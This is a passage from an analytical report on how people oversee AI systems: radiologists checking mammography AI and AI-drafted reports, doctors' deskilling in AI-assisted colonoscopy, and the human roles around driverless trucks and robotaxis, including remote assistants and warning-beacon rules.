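Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, counted the errors that second readers caught. Either the AI or a radiologist marked each mammogram first, and the second reader, always a radiologist, could then accept, remove or add marks. Across 1,760 double readings, the second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed and cleared 193 of 394 false alarms. They also dismissed 13 of 316 correctly marked cancers and raised 55 false alarms in 998 correctly cleared cases.

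Altogether, they corrected 48 percent of errors and overturned 5 percent of correct results, reducing the number of wrong results from 446 to 301. Checking reduced the total because the first readers were wrong a quarter of the time. If the first readers had been wrong less than about 10 percent of the time, checking with the same rates of correction and overturning would have added more errors than it removed, though it might still have prevented more harm than it caused.

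The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. For first readings of equal accuracy, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI, rather than a colleague, had read first, mainly because second readers removed the AI's false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was human or AI raised the share of cases they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 percent. By contrast, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced other doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Sossavi's readers had all seen figures on the AI's performance, which may have made them more critical of its marks.

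### Reading first, showing uncertainty and explaining

One safeguard is to have radiologists record an opinion before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who did this were slightly more accurate than those who saw the AI's opinion immediately when the AI was wrong (66 percent versus 62 percent), and slightly less accurate when it was right (94 percent versus 96 percent). These figures cover the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree, and the differences may be due to chance. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's opinion, or about 5 percent of the answers that disagreed with it. They avoided the AI's mistakes largely by ignoring its advice, although it was more accurate than they were.

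Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's grade helped even less in an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's grades by one category. Radiologists followed the altered grade in 36.1 percent of cases when they saw it before reading, and abandoned a correct reading for it in 33.9 percent when they saw it afterward. Reading first would also probably lose much of the time AI saves, since the radiologist still has to do a full reading.

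Pesapane's team then added heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The two rates fell by about half, to 17.8 and 17.2 percent. The least experienced readers benefited most. When they saw the AI's grade first, their rate fell from 41.7 to 20.0 percent. However, the heatmap session always came last, so the readers had already seen the images twice. The heatmaps may also have exposed the manipulation. If the researchers altered the grade but not the heatmap, the two would sometimes conflict, whereas the heatmap for a real AI error would tend to match the grade.

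*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* reports that optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81 percent of responses without AI, 75 percent when they saw the AI's diagnosis, and 68 percent when they also saw its map of the features in the scan. Such an explanation can apparently make an ambiguous result more convincing.

Dratsch recommended displaying the AI's confidence, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. Agarwal's radiologists saw this confidence as probabilities, and did worse when the AI was uncertain. Withholding uncertain predictions might work better, though a radiologist could then take a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. Little evidence so far supports teaching people about the tool. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency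 on Radiologists’ Trust*, neither the type of introductory tutorial nor the type of AI output significantly changed how radiologists assessed lung nodules.

### From the test room to the clinic

These percentages don't apply directly to hospitals. Two-thirds of the mammograms in Taib's test showed cancer, compared with perhaps 0.4 percent in North American screening (Wolfe, Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Readers who noticed this might have trusted it less than they would a good tool in daily use, so the experiment may understate automation bias. Cancers are also easier to miss when they are rare, as Evans and colleagues found.

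*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared test readings with the original screening decisions on the same patients. Without AI, the radiologists in the test had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screeners. With AI, their sensitivity fell by 7 percent, their specificity rose by 28 percent and they worked 38 percent faster. The direction of the effect matches Taib's result, but test readers are much more willing to recall patients even without AI, so the size of the effect in the clinic could be quite different.

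The gap is not always large. The radiologists in Agarwal's study were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. That study was also unusually large. Most of the others had between three and 27 readers, too few to show much about how individuals differ.

Taib's readers had little previous experience with AI. With more practice, they might learn where the tool fails, or they might grow used to it being right. Paola Clauser, a Vienna radiologist quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced users may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the AI less accurate. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images from its own patients.

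## Trials and service records from screening and hospital imaging

Breast screening programmes can check the laboratory results against what happens to patients, because a missed cancer is usually diagnosed later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If radiologists or their software miss more cancers, the rate of interval cancers should rise.

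The rate also includes many cancers that were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31 percent) and nothing suspicious in the other 82. Even perfect reading would leave a substantial number of interval cancers, which makes it harder to detect a difference between two screening methods.

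### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

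| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the amount of reading by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, which Gommers and colleagues defined as an interval cancer rate no more than 20 percent higher. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This establishes non-inferiority but doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

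The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer, though less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of about 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the groups were the same size, most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years without AI support. Earlier treatment may help some of these women, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

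MASAI tested the whole arrangement of triage, scores, marks and radiologists. No group had AI reading alone, so the trial can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. It also can't show how many cancers they dismissed because a low score reassured them, though any such losses were too small to make the arrangement much worse overall. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, said the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

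An earlier Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, which AuntMinnie describes, comes closer to isolating the radiologist's contribution. AI and two radiologists read the same mammograms independently. Reading by AI alone led to 246 detected cancers, AI with one radiologist to 261, and AI with both radiologists to 269. One radiologist therefore caught 15 (65 percent) of the 23 known cancers that the AI missed. The true share must be lower, because the 23 exclude cancers that all three missed. The share might fall much further if the radiologist could see the AI's output, as it did in Taib's experiment, from 71 to 39 percent.

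### Two kinds of help in the German programme

PRAIM, a study in the German mammography screening programme, separately counted what the software and the radiologists each added to the other's work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, as is usual in Germany, and each could choose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI from the Berlin company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 examinations for which at least one radiologist used the viewer.

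The software tagged 57 percent of all examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag before they started reading. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent that it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists first read these without help. The software displayed an alert only after they had judged one to be normal, so the alert could not influence their first judgement. It marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

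The AI group's results show what happened when software and radiologists disagreed:

| | Software questions a radiologist's "normal" | Radiologists question the software's "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations concerned | 2,233 alerts shown | 154,891 tagged normal |
| Taken further | 1,077 alerts accepted | 8,032 sent to a consensus meeting |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
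| Women recalled per cancer found | 2.7 | 95 |

The safety net led radiologists to about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second reader might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

Reading the examinations tagged normal took much more work per cancer found. Radiologists averaged 39 seconds per reading and each examination was read twice, so finding one cancer took roughly 170 hours of reading. The added detection is still unknown because the study could not yet count the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

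The control group provides some evidence on whether the tag made radiologists less careful. The software also classified 107,164 of that group's examinations as normal, but the ordinary viewer did not display this. Radiologists found 25 cancers among them, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The lower rate in the AI group looks like automation bias, but radiologists in that group recalled slightly more of the women whose examinations had the tag (1.23 percent, against 1.08 percent in the control group), and we would expect them to recall fewer if the tag had reassured them. The cancer counts are also small, and some radiologists had seen the tag in their case list before they chose a viewer.

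That choice also complicates the study's main result. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the cases tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. Without correction, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. After weighting the cases to correct for the radiologists' choices, Eisemann and colleagues estimated rates of 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6 percent, with a similar recall rate. The correction is reasonable, but more than half of the apparent benefit depends on it. Much of the increase was also in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so.

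Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7 percent above the control group instead of 17.6 percent, and recalls would have been 15 percent below it. Radiologists would have had 57 percent less to read.

### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

In September 2026 Vara received European certification for its software to report real patients' examinations as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the certificate covers only organised screening and that at least one radiologist must read any examination the software does not clear. National guidelines determine whether a programme can use the software. Vara presents PRAIM as the basis for the certificate, but radiologists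 in PRAIM read every mammogram, so the study only simulated reporting without them. Stefan Bunk, one of the study's main authors, is a co-founder of Vara.

Software for mammography has until now worked alongside radiologists. Companies began selling computer-aided detection in the early 2000s. These early tools marked areas for a radiologist to inspect but did not rate how suspicious they were. Vara describes false alarms as their recurring problem. Later products also rated how suspicious each marked area was. With both kinds of tool, a radiologist still looked at the image and had at least a chance of noticing something the software had not marked.

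For the examinations it clears, Vara replaces this review with a monitoring system called ATMON. The system tracks each site's operating point (the balance between clearing too many cases and too few), changes in mammography equipment, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists.

Such checks should work well for sudden faults that affect many images. Suppose a site screens 100 women a day and the software normally clears 57 of them. If it started clearing 75 after the site replaced a machine, the change would stand out within a day or two. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a problem of this kind. When researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, the data differed enough from their earlier test data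 to require a new threshold.

A small rise in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.7 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged normal in the two groups combined. A site that screens 2,000 women a month might find about 12 cancers and let the software clear 57 percent of examinations. If the software started to clear three times as many cancers, the site would find only about 0.4 fewer a month. Its monthly count typically varies by three or four through chance, so the decline would take more than 25 years to exceed two standard errors. Across 250,000 screenings a month, roughly the volume that Vara reports, the same decline would become visible in about three months, but only if it affected every site.

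A programme's overall detection rate can hide other failures. If the programme begins to invite older women, who have more breast cancer, the rate may rise even while the software misses a larger share of cancers. A problem with one uncommon type of cancer might barely change the rate. Interval cancers would reveal such failures more directly, but they can take two years to appear.

Testing the software on past cancers is faster, but the result depends on which cancers are used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of another product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 percent. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers its radiologists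 had found would see an improvement that did not extend to the cancers they had missed.

The remedy also depends on having radiologists available. If software clears 57 percent of examinations, returning to full reading more than doubles the workload. A programme that adopted the software because of a staff shortage may not have enough radiologists for this. Those it has may be out of practice with ordinary cases, much like the staff in Gan and Gan's model when their checker fails. Someone would also have to reread the examinations that the software cleared before the alarm, because otherwise women whose cancers it missed would keep their normal results.

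A programme could reasonably accept these risks. The known harm in PRAIM would have been 20 missed cancers among almost 155,000 examinations, and radiologists could spend their time on more difficult cases. But people would oversee only the software's average performance, and nobody could catch an error in a particular patient's result.

### Reports that radiologists edit and sign

When software drafts radiology reports, a radiologist remains responsible for every case. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) describes a study of such drafts in a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area between November 2023 and April 2024. The study compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the tool.

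Average reporting time fell 15.5 percent, from 189 to 160 seconds, compared with 24 percent in Acosta's laboratory experiment. The words radiologists added, removed or replaced amounted to a median of 31 percent of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63 percent for other X-rays. For a quarter of the chest X-rays, though, the figure was 16 percent or less.

Editing rates are a poor measure of oversight. A radiologist may rewrite half a report to suit a personal style and still miss a fracture that the draft left out, or may leave a draft unchanged because it is correct.

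Like Acosta's team, Huang and colleagues did not report how many of the drafts' errors remained in the signed reports, but they did check the quality of those reports. Other radiologists rated 800 of them without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the others. These similar counts are reassuring about errors that someone noticed, but an error that both the software and the radiologist missed would be corrected only if someone found it later.

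One part of the study did compare the software's findings with the radiologists'. In 33 of 97,651 X-rays, radiologists found an unexpected pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung, which can be dangerous) serious enough to report to the clinical team. The software flagged 24 of these and missed nine. In eight of the nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain. The comparison treated the radiologists' reports as correct, so it could not include any case that both had missed.

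The software could also have helped when staff were slow to spot a problem. In one case, a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax and the emergency department discharged the patient. The department called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist reviewed the X-ray. The software was running in the background and did not send its alerts to staff.

Aidoc, a radiology AI vendor, released more favourable results in November 2026 for First Read, a drafting tool still under investigation. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports the company's preliminary figures from a blinded review of more than 20,000 cases. Reviewers found discrepancies in 2.4 percent of CT reports written with the tool and 4.4 percent of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3 and 4.8 percent.

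If these results hold up, patients would get better reports, but the figures don't measure how much the radiologists contributed. The 2.4 percent discrepancy rate in signed CT reports could mean that 10 percent of the drafts were wrong and radiologists fixed about three-quarters of them without adding errors, or that 2.4 percent of the drafts were wrong and radiologists signed everything unread.

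### Colonoscopies without AI

Radiologists and other doctors can correct AI only if they keep the skill to work without it. The best-known evidence that they may lose this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

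Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). In the three months after it, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies done with AI switched off (22.4 percent). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

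The assignment by date allows a fair comparison between examinations with and without AI after the software arrived. The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, however, occurred between two periods, and other things besides AI changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have worked faster, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

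Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI also had the largest declines, as we would expect if their earlier results had been unusually good by chance. Even with AI switched on, the detection rate was only 25.3 percent, below the rate before AI, although AI had raised detection by an average of 8 percentage points in randomised trials. Either the doctors had become too much less effective for AI to make up the difference, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

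Even if AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose their skill. They may instead have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected computer support. A hospital might be able to correct inattention quickly, but lost skill would require retraining. Budzyń and colleagues also point out that if doctors perform worse without AI because they have become used to it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefits.

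Later studies have not reproduced the decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations with at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
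|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a decline in odds as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller one. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any harmful effect might disappear once doctors stop using AI.

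A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so examinations with and without it took place over the same three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and it continued to improve among doctors who had started with high detection rates. This study was also observational and covered only one hospital, and three years of practice could have offset some harm from AI.

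To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, test everyone without it, and then swap the groups. Comparing doctors over the same months would separate the effect of AI from changes in patients and workload. The answer may differ for people who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI performed better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

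## What people do around driverless trucks

Most people who work around a driverless truck never see it drive, whereas a radiologist who doubts the software can look at the same scan.

### One load from Dallas to Houston

Suppose a company in Dallas sends a trailer of packaged food to a customer in Houston. Warehouse staff load the trailer and secure the goods. A local driver takes it to a terminal, where a technician couples it to the driverless truck, connects the brake hoses, inspects the tyres and sensors, and refuels. The truck then drives itself down the highway. Its software can send a request for guidance to a remote assistant, and if a tyre blows, the operating company sends someone out. At a terminal near Houston, another local driver collects the trailer and delivers it.

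Those local stretches may not need drivers for much longer. Overdrive reports that by February 2026 Aurora had started automated deliveries to customers' own sites, but with a safety operator in each truck because it had not yet validated these routes for driverless runs.

| Person | Could they notice bad driving? | Could they stop the truck? |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse staff | No | Only before it leaves |
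| Technician at the terminal | No, but they may find a worn brake or a dirty sensor | Only before it leaves |
| Local driver | Not on the highway | Not on the highway |
| Safety operator on a route under test | Yes | Yes |
| Observer in the driver's seat | Yes | Perhaps physically, but Aurora gives them no such role |
| Roadside specialist in the back seat | Perhaps | Not part of the job |
| Remote assistant | Usually only after the truck sends a request | Depends on the company |
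| Breakdown crew | No, they arrive afterwards | It has already stopped |
| Police officer or nearby motorist | Yes | An officer may be able to, through remote staff |

Only the safety operator clearly has both a view of the road and the job of intervening. The technician can prevent some hardware failures, but an inspection in Dallas does not indicate how the software will respond to a stalled car 100 miles later.

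When a truck has nobody in the cab, people in other vehicles are best placed to see it swerve, but they have little power over it. Bot Auto, a driverless trucking company in Houston, publishes a guide for emergency services on how to disengage its software. The guide lists pulling out the parking-brake buttons, shifting into neutral and calling a 24-hour line. The first two require someone at the controls, so in practice the truck must already have stopped. A motorist could report a moving truck by phone, but at 65 miles an hour it would travel more than a mile during each minute of the call.

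### Aurora's observers

When Aurora launched its driverless service in April 2025, observers already rode in the back of the cab on some trips. According to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*, they were there when the company expected bad weather, which the software could not yet handle. The truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could switch to manual driving and finish the trip.

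Urmson said Paccar asked for the observer to move to the driver's seat in May because of "certain prototype parts" in the truck itself. He was confident that Aurora did not need anyone there for safety. Paccar declined to comment.

Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer "will be able to intervene if needed". An Aurora spokesperson denied this in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025), saying that observers could sit in any seat and did not intervene while the truck was driving itself. The spokesperson said the observers' job was to help get the truck moving again after it had pulled over.

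Both accounts could be partly right. A licensed driver at a working steering wheel can probably grab it, whatever the job description. But someone whose employer has told them that they have no part in the driving is likely to hesitate, and would have all the disadvantages of a person who has only been watching. By Aurora's own account, the observer had no real role in handling driving failures but was useful once the truck had stopped. Paccar's aim is less clear. If a prototype part failed, the software would still have to bring the truck to a safe stop, so Paccar may have wanted someone to help with the recovery afterwards, or it may have wanted a human at the wheel regardless of what Aurora called them.

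Aurora also had a reason to insist that observers never intervened. If observers had prevented even a few crashes, the miles driven with them aboard would be weak evidence of how safe the truck was without them.

The observer's ambiguous role became a legal question in February 2026, when Aurora added a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Aurora told Overdrive that the limits on driving time did not apply to observers, though the rules on time on duty still did because observers hold commercial licences. This position is consistent if the truck does not depend on the observer, because a tired observer then endangers no one. But it also means that Aurora cannot present the observer as a safeguard. At 65 miles an hour the trip takes more than 15 hours, and a driver may not drive after the 14th hour of a shift. Aurora wanted the observer only to take the wheel if the truck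 pulled over, but an observer on duty since Fort Worth presumably could not legally do so just short of Phoenix.

Aurora's second-generation trucks, unveiled in July 2026, do not require a human in the cab. On longer routes a roadside assistance specialist may sit in the back, but a spokeswoman told Transport Topics that these employees are not there to handle or observe the driving. In effect, Aurora has kept people for recovery work but no longer seats them where they appear to supervise the truck. They may also have less recovery work to do, because Aurora says its February software update lets the trucks drive in fog, rain and high winds, which sidelined the fleet about 40 percent of the time in 2025.

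The number of driverless trucks is still small. Aurora expected to have 10 running at the end of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). In July 2026 it planned to have 200 by the end of the year, which would mean adding eight or nine a week, and its supplier was due to reach 20 a week by December. Kodiak, a competitor, had 10 driverless trucks working for Atlas Energy Solutions in late 2025. It had not started its long-haul service by September 2026, when Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that it still planned to launch by the end of the year and had completed 93 percent of its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Even if both companies met their targets, the country would probably have only a few hundred driverless trucks.

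### Remote advice and remote driving

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora was the only trucking company, and the others mostly run robotaxis. In their replies, the companies distinguished two jobs that people often confuse: remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle information or suggestions while the software continues to drive, and remote driving, in which the person controls the steering and speed.

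Aurora allows only the first. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that specialists answer requests that a truck sends in situations such as an unusual road closure. The software follows a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should still be safe, for example because it can pull off the freeway.

In an example from Motional's reply, a robotaxi meets unfamiliar traffic controls near a drop-off point, stops, and sends its remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An assistant there, who sees the surroundings through the car's exterior cameras and sensors, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The software then checks the road again before the car moves. At Zoox, assistants can also hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up and see its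 planned next move. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| Bot Auto (trucks) | Switch on hazard lights, help shut a truck down at an officer's direction | United States | Not part of the inquiry |
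| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, so far only in training | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | About 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, reposition the car, and as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back |

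Most of these delay figures come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which treats delay as a safety risk and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a truck at 65 miles an hour travels almost nine metres, while a Tesla at its 10-mile-an-hour limit travels a little over one. Delay matters much less when an assistant is advising a stopped vehicle. Waymo's assistants take seconds to answer, so the extra tenth of a second added by connecting from the Philippines makes little difference. It matters more whether those assistants know American traffic law, because about half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules in the US and leaves the most complex tasks to a team there.

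No company gave an official ratio of vehicles to remote staff, but Waymo's reply allows an estimate. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, though some cars would have been parked or charging. Waymo also reported more than 4 million driverless miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour an assistant is on duty. An assistant could not watch that much driving closely, and Waymo does not ask its assistants to do so.

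The cars could need help often and still produce these figures. If each request took a minute, the same 70 people could answer one for every six miles driven. All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo argues that the number of requests would be misleading because its software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. Waymo could instead have published the number of answers its software used.

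The work also changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles. That share is now about 6 percent, because the cars have become better at going around obstacles by themselves. Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so the work may have shrunk or just shifted to other problems.

Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's shifts last less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Long shifts matter less for people who answer requests than for people who watch for rare failures, though a specialist near the end of a 12-hour night shift may still give worse advice. Some of Aurora's specialists are former vehicle operators with commercial licences, but the job requires only an ordinary driving licence, so later recruits may never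 have driven a truck.

### Failures that produce no request

Nearly all of this help begins with a request from the vehicle. Waymo wrote that its assistants "are not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles". Tesla's staff can connect to a car only if internal software assigns it to them. Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the assistance tool.

Remote assistance suits failures that the software flags, such as a truck stopping at a closed road. If the software wrongly classifies the lane ahead as clear, the first sign of trouble at the remote centre may be a collision alert. Waymo says that remote assistance is not meant to help its cars avoid collisions, so remote staff probably detect almost no sudden failures that the software misses.

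Slower failures can also occur without the vehicle requesting help. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. Software that has not recognised a flare will not request help with it. In these cases the firefighters or police at the scene notice the failure and need a quick way to reach someone who can intervene.

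Bot Auto's remote assistants speak directly to officers at the roadside and can help shut the truck down if an officer tells them to. Because the officer sees the problem and the assistant acts on it from elsewhere, this depends on the phone call between them. The assistants also monitor operations from a control centre, which may let them notice that a truck has left its route or stopped for no apparent reason. This monitoring is a useful check on a trip's progress, but it's much less likely to reveal that a truck is following other vehicles too closely.

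A robotaxi passenger can notice that the car is behaving strangely and call for help, and Tesla's staff answer requests from riders as well as from the software. A truck with no one aboard lacks this source of detection, so results from robotaxis may overstate how many of its failures a company would hear about.

Remote assistants can also introduce errors. Markey's office describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Every company had assured the senator that its software would reject dangerous advice. The incident shows that this check can fail, though not how often. The software may request help because it cannot interpret a scene, and it then has little basis for checking the answer.

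### How beacons replaced a walk along the road

For a time, US trucking rules effectively required a person in the truck for a reason unrelated to driving. When a truck breaks down on a highway, somebody has to set out three reflective triangles, or flares, to warn approaching traffic. Flashing beacons could not be used instead because the rules also require a truck's exterior lamps to burn steadily. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, refused an exemption for driverless trucks in December 2024, in a notice that sets out both requirements (Federal Register, 2024). Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called the triangle rule a de facto requirement for a human driver.

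Aurora challenged the refusal in court the following month. In October 2025 the agency let Aurora use flashing beacons on the cab. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) covered three months at a time and would be renewed unless Aurora broke the terms or the agency found a safety deficiency. Aurora then announced, in *An update on warning beacons*, that it would drop its lawsuit. Other companies could use the waiver if they notified the agency, and Kodiak did so, according to CCJ's *Trucking news and briefs for Thursday, April 16, 2026* (2026).

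In October 2026 the agency replaced these short waivers with a five-year exemption, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*. According to Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, the exemption covers Aurora and other operators that meet certain criteria, but not ordinary trucks. Their drivers must still get out and place the triangles.

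Warning triangles stand some distance behind the truck, so a driver coming around a bend may see one before the truck itself. A beacon starts flashing at once and nobody has to walk beside fast traffic to set it up, but it can only warn from the cab. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, questioned whether beacons were safe enough. The Texas Trucking Association argued in a comment published by CDLLife that they are at least as effective as triangles, and that the agency could monitor the results and later consider them for all trucks. The best test would be to compare how often other vehicles hit stopped trucks using each kind of warning. With a few hundred trucks using beacons, it could take years to collect enough cases.

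The exemption shows how quickly a remaining human role can disappear when it depends on an equipment rule. The regulator accepted a beacon as another way to warn traffic, so Aurora did not have to build a robot to place warning triangles. The driver who used to place them could also look over the truck and notice smoke or leaking fuel. With only the beacon, nobody may notice such a problem until help arrives, unless the truck's own sensors detect it.

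### The dispute over a required operator

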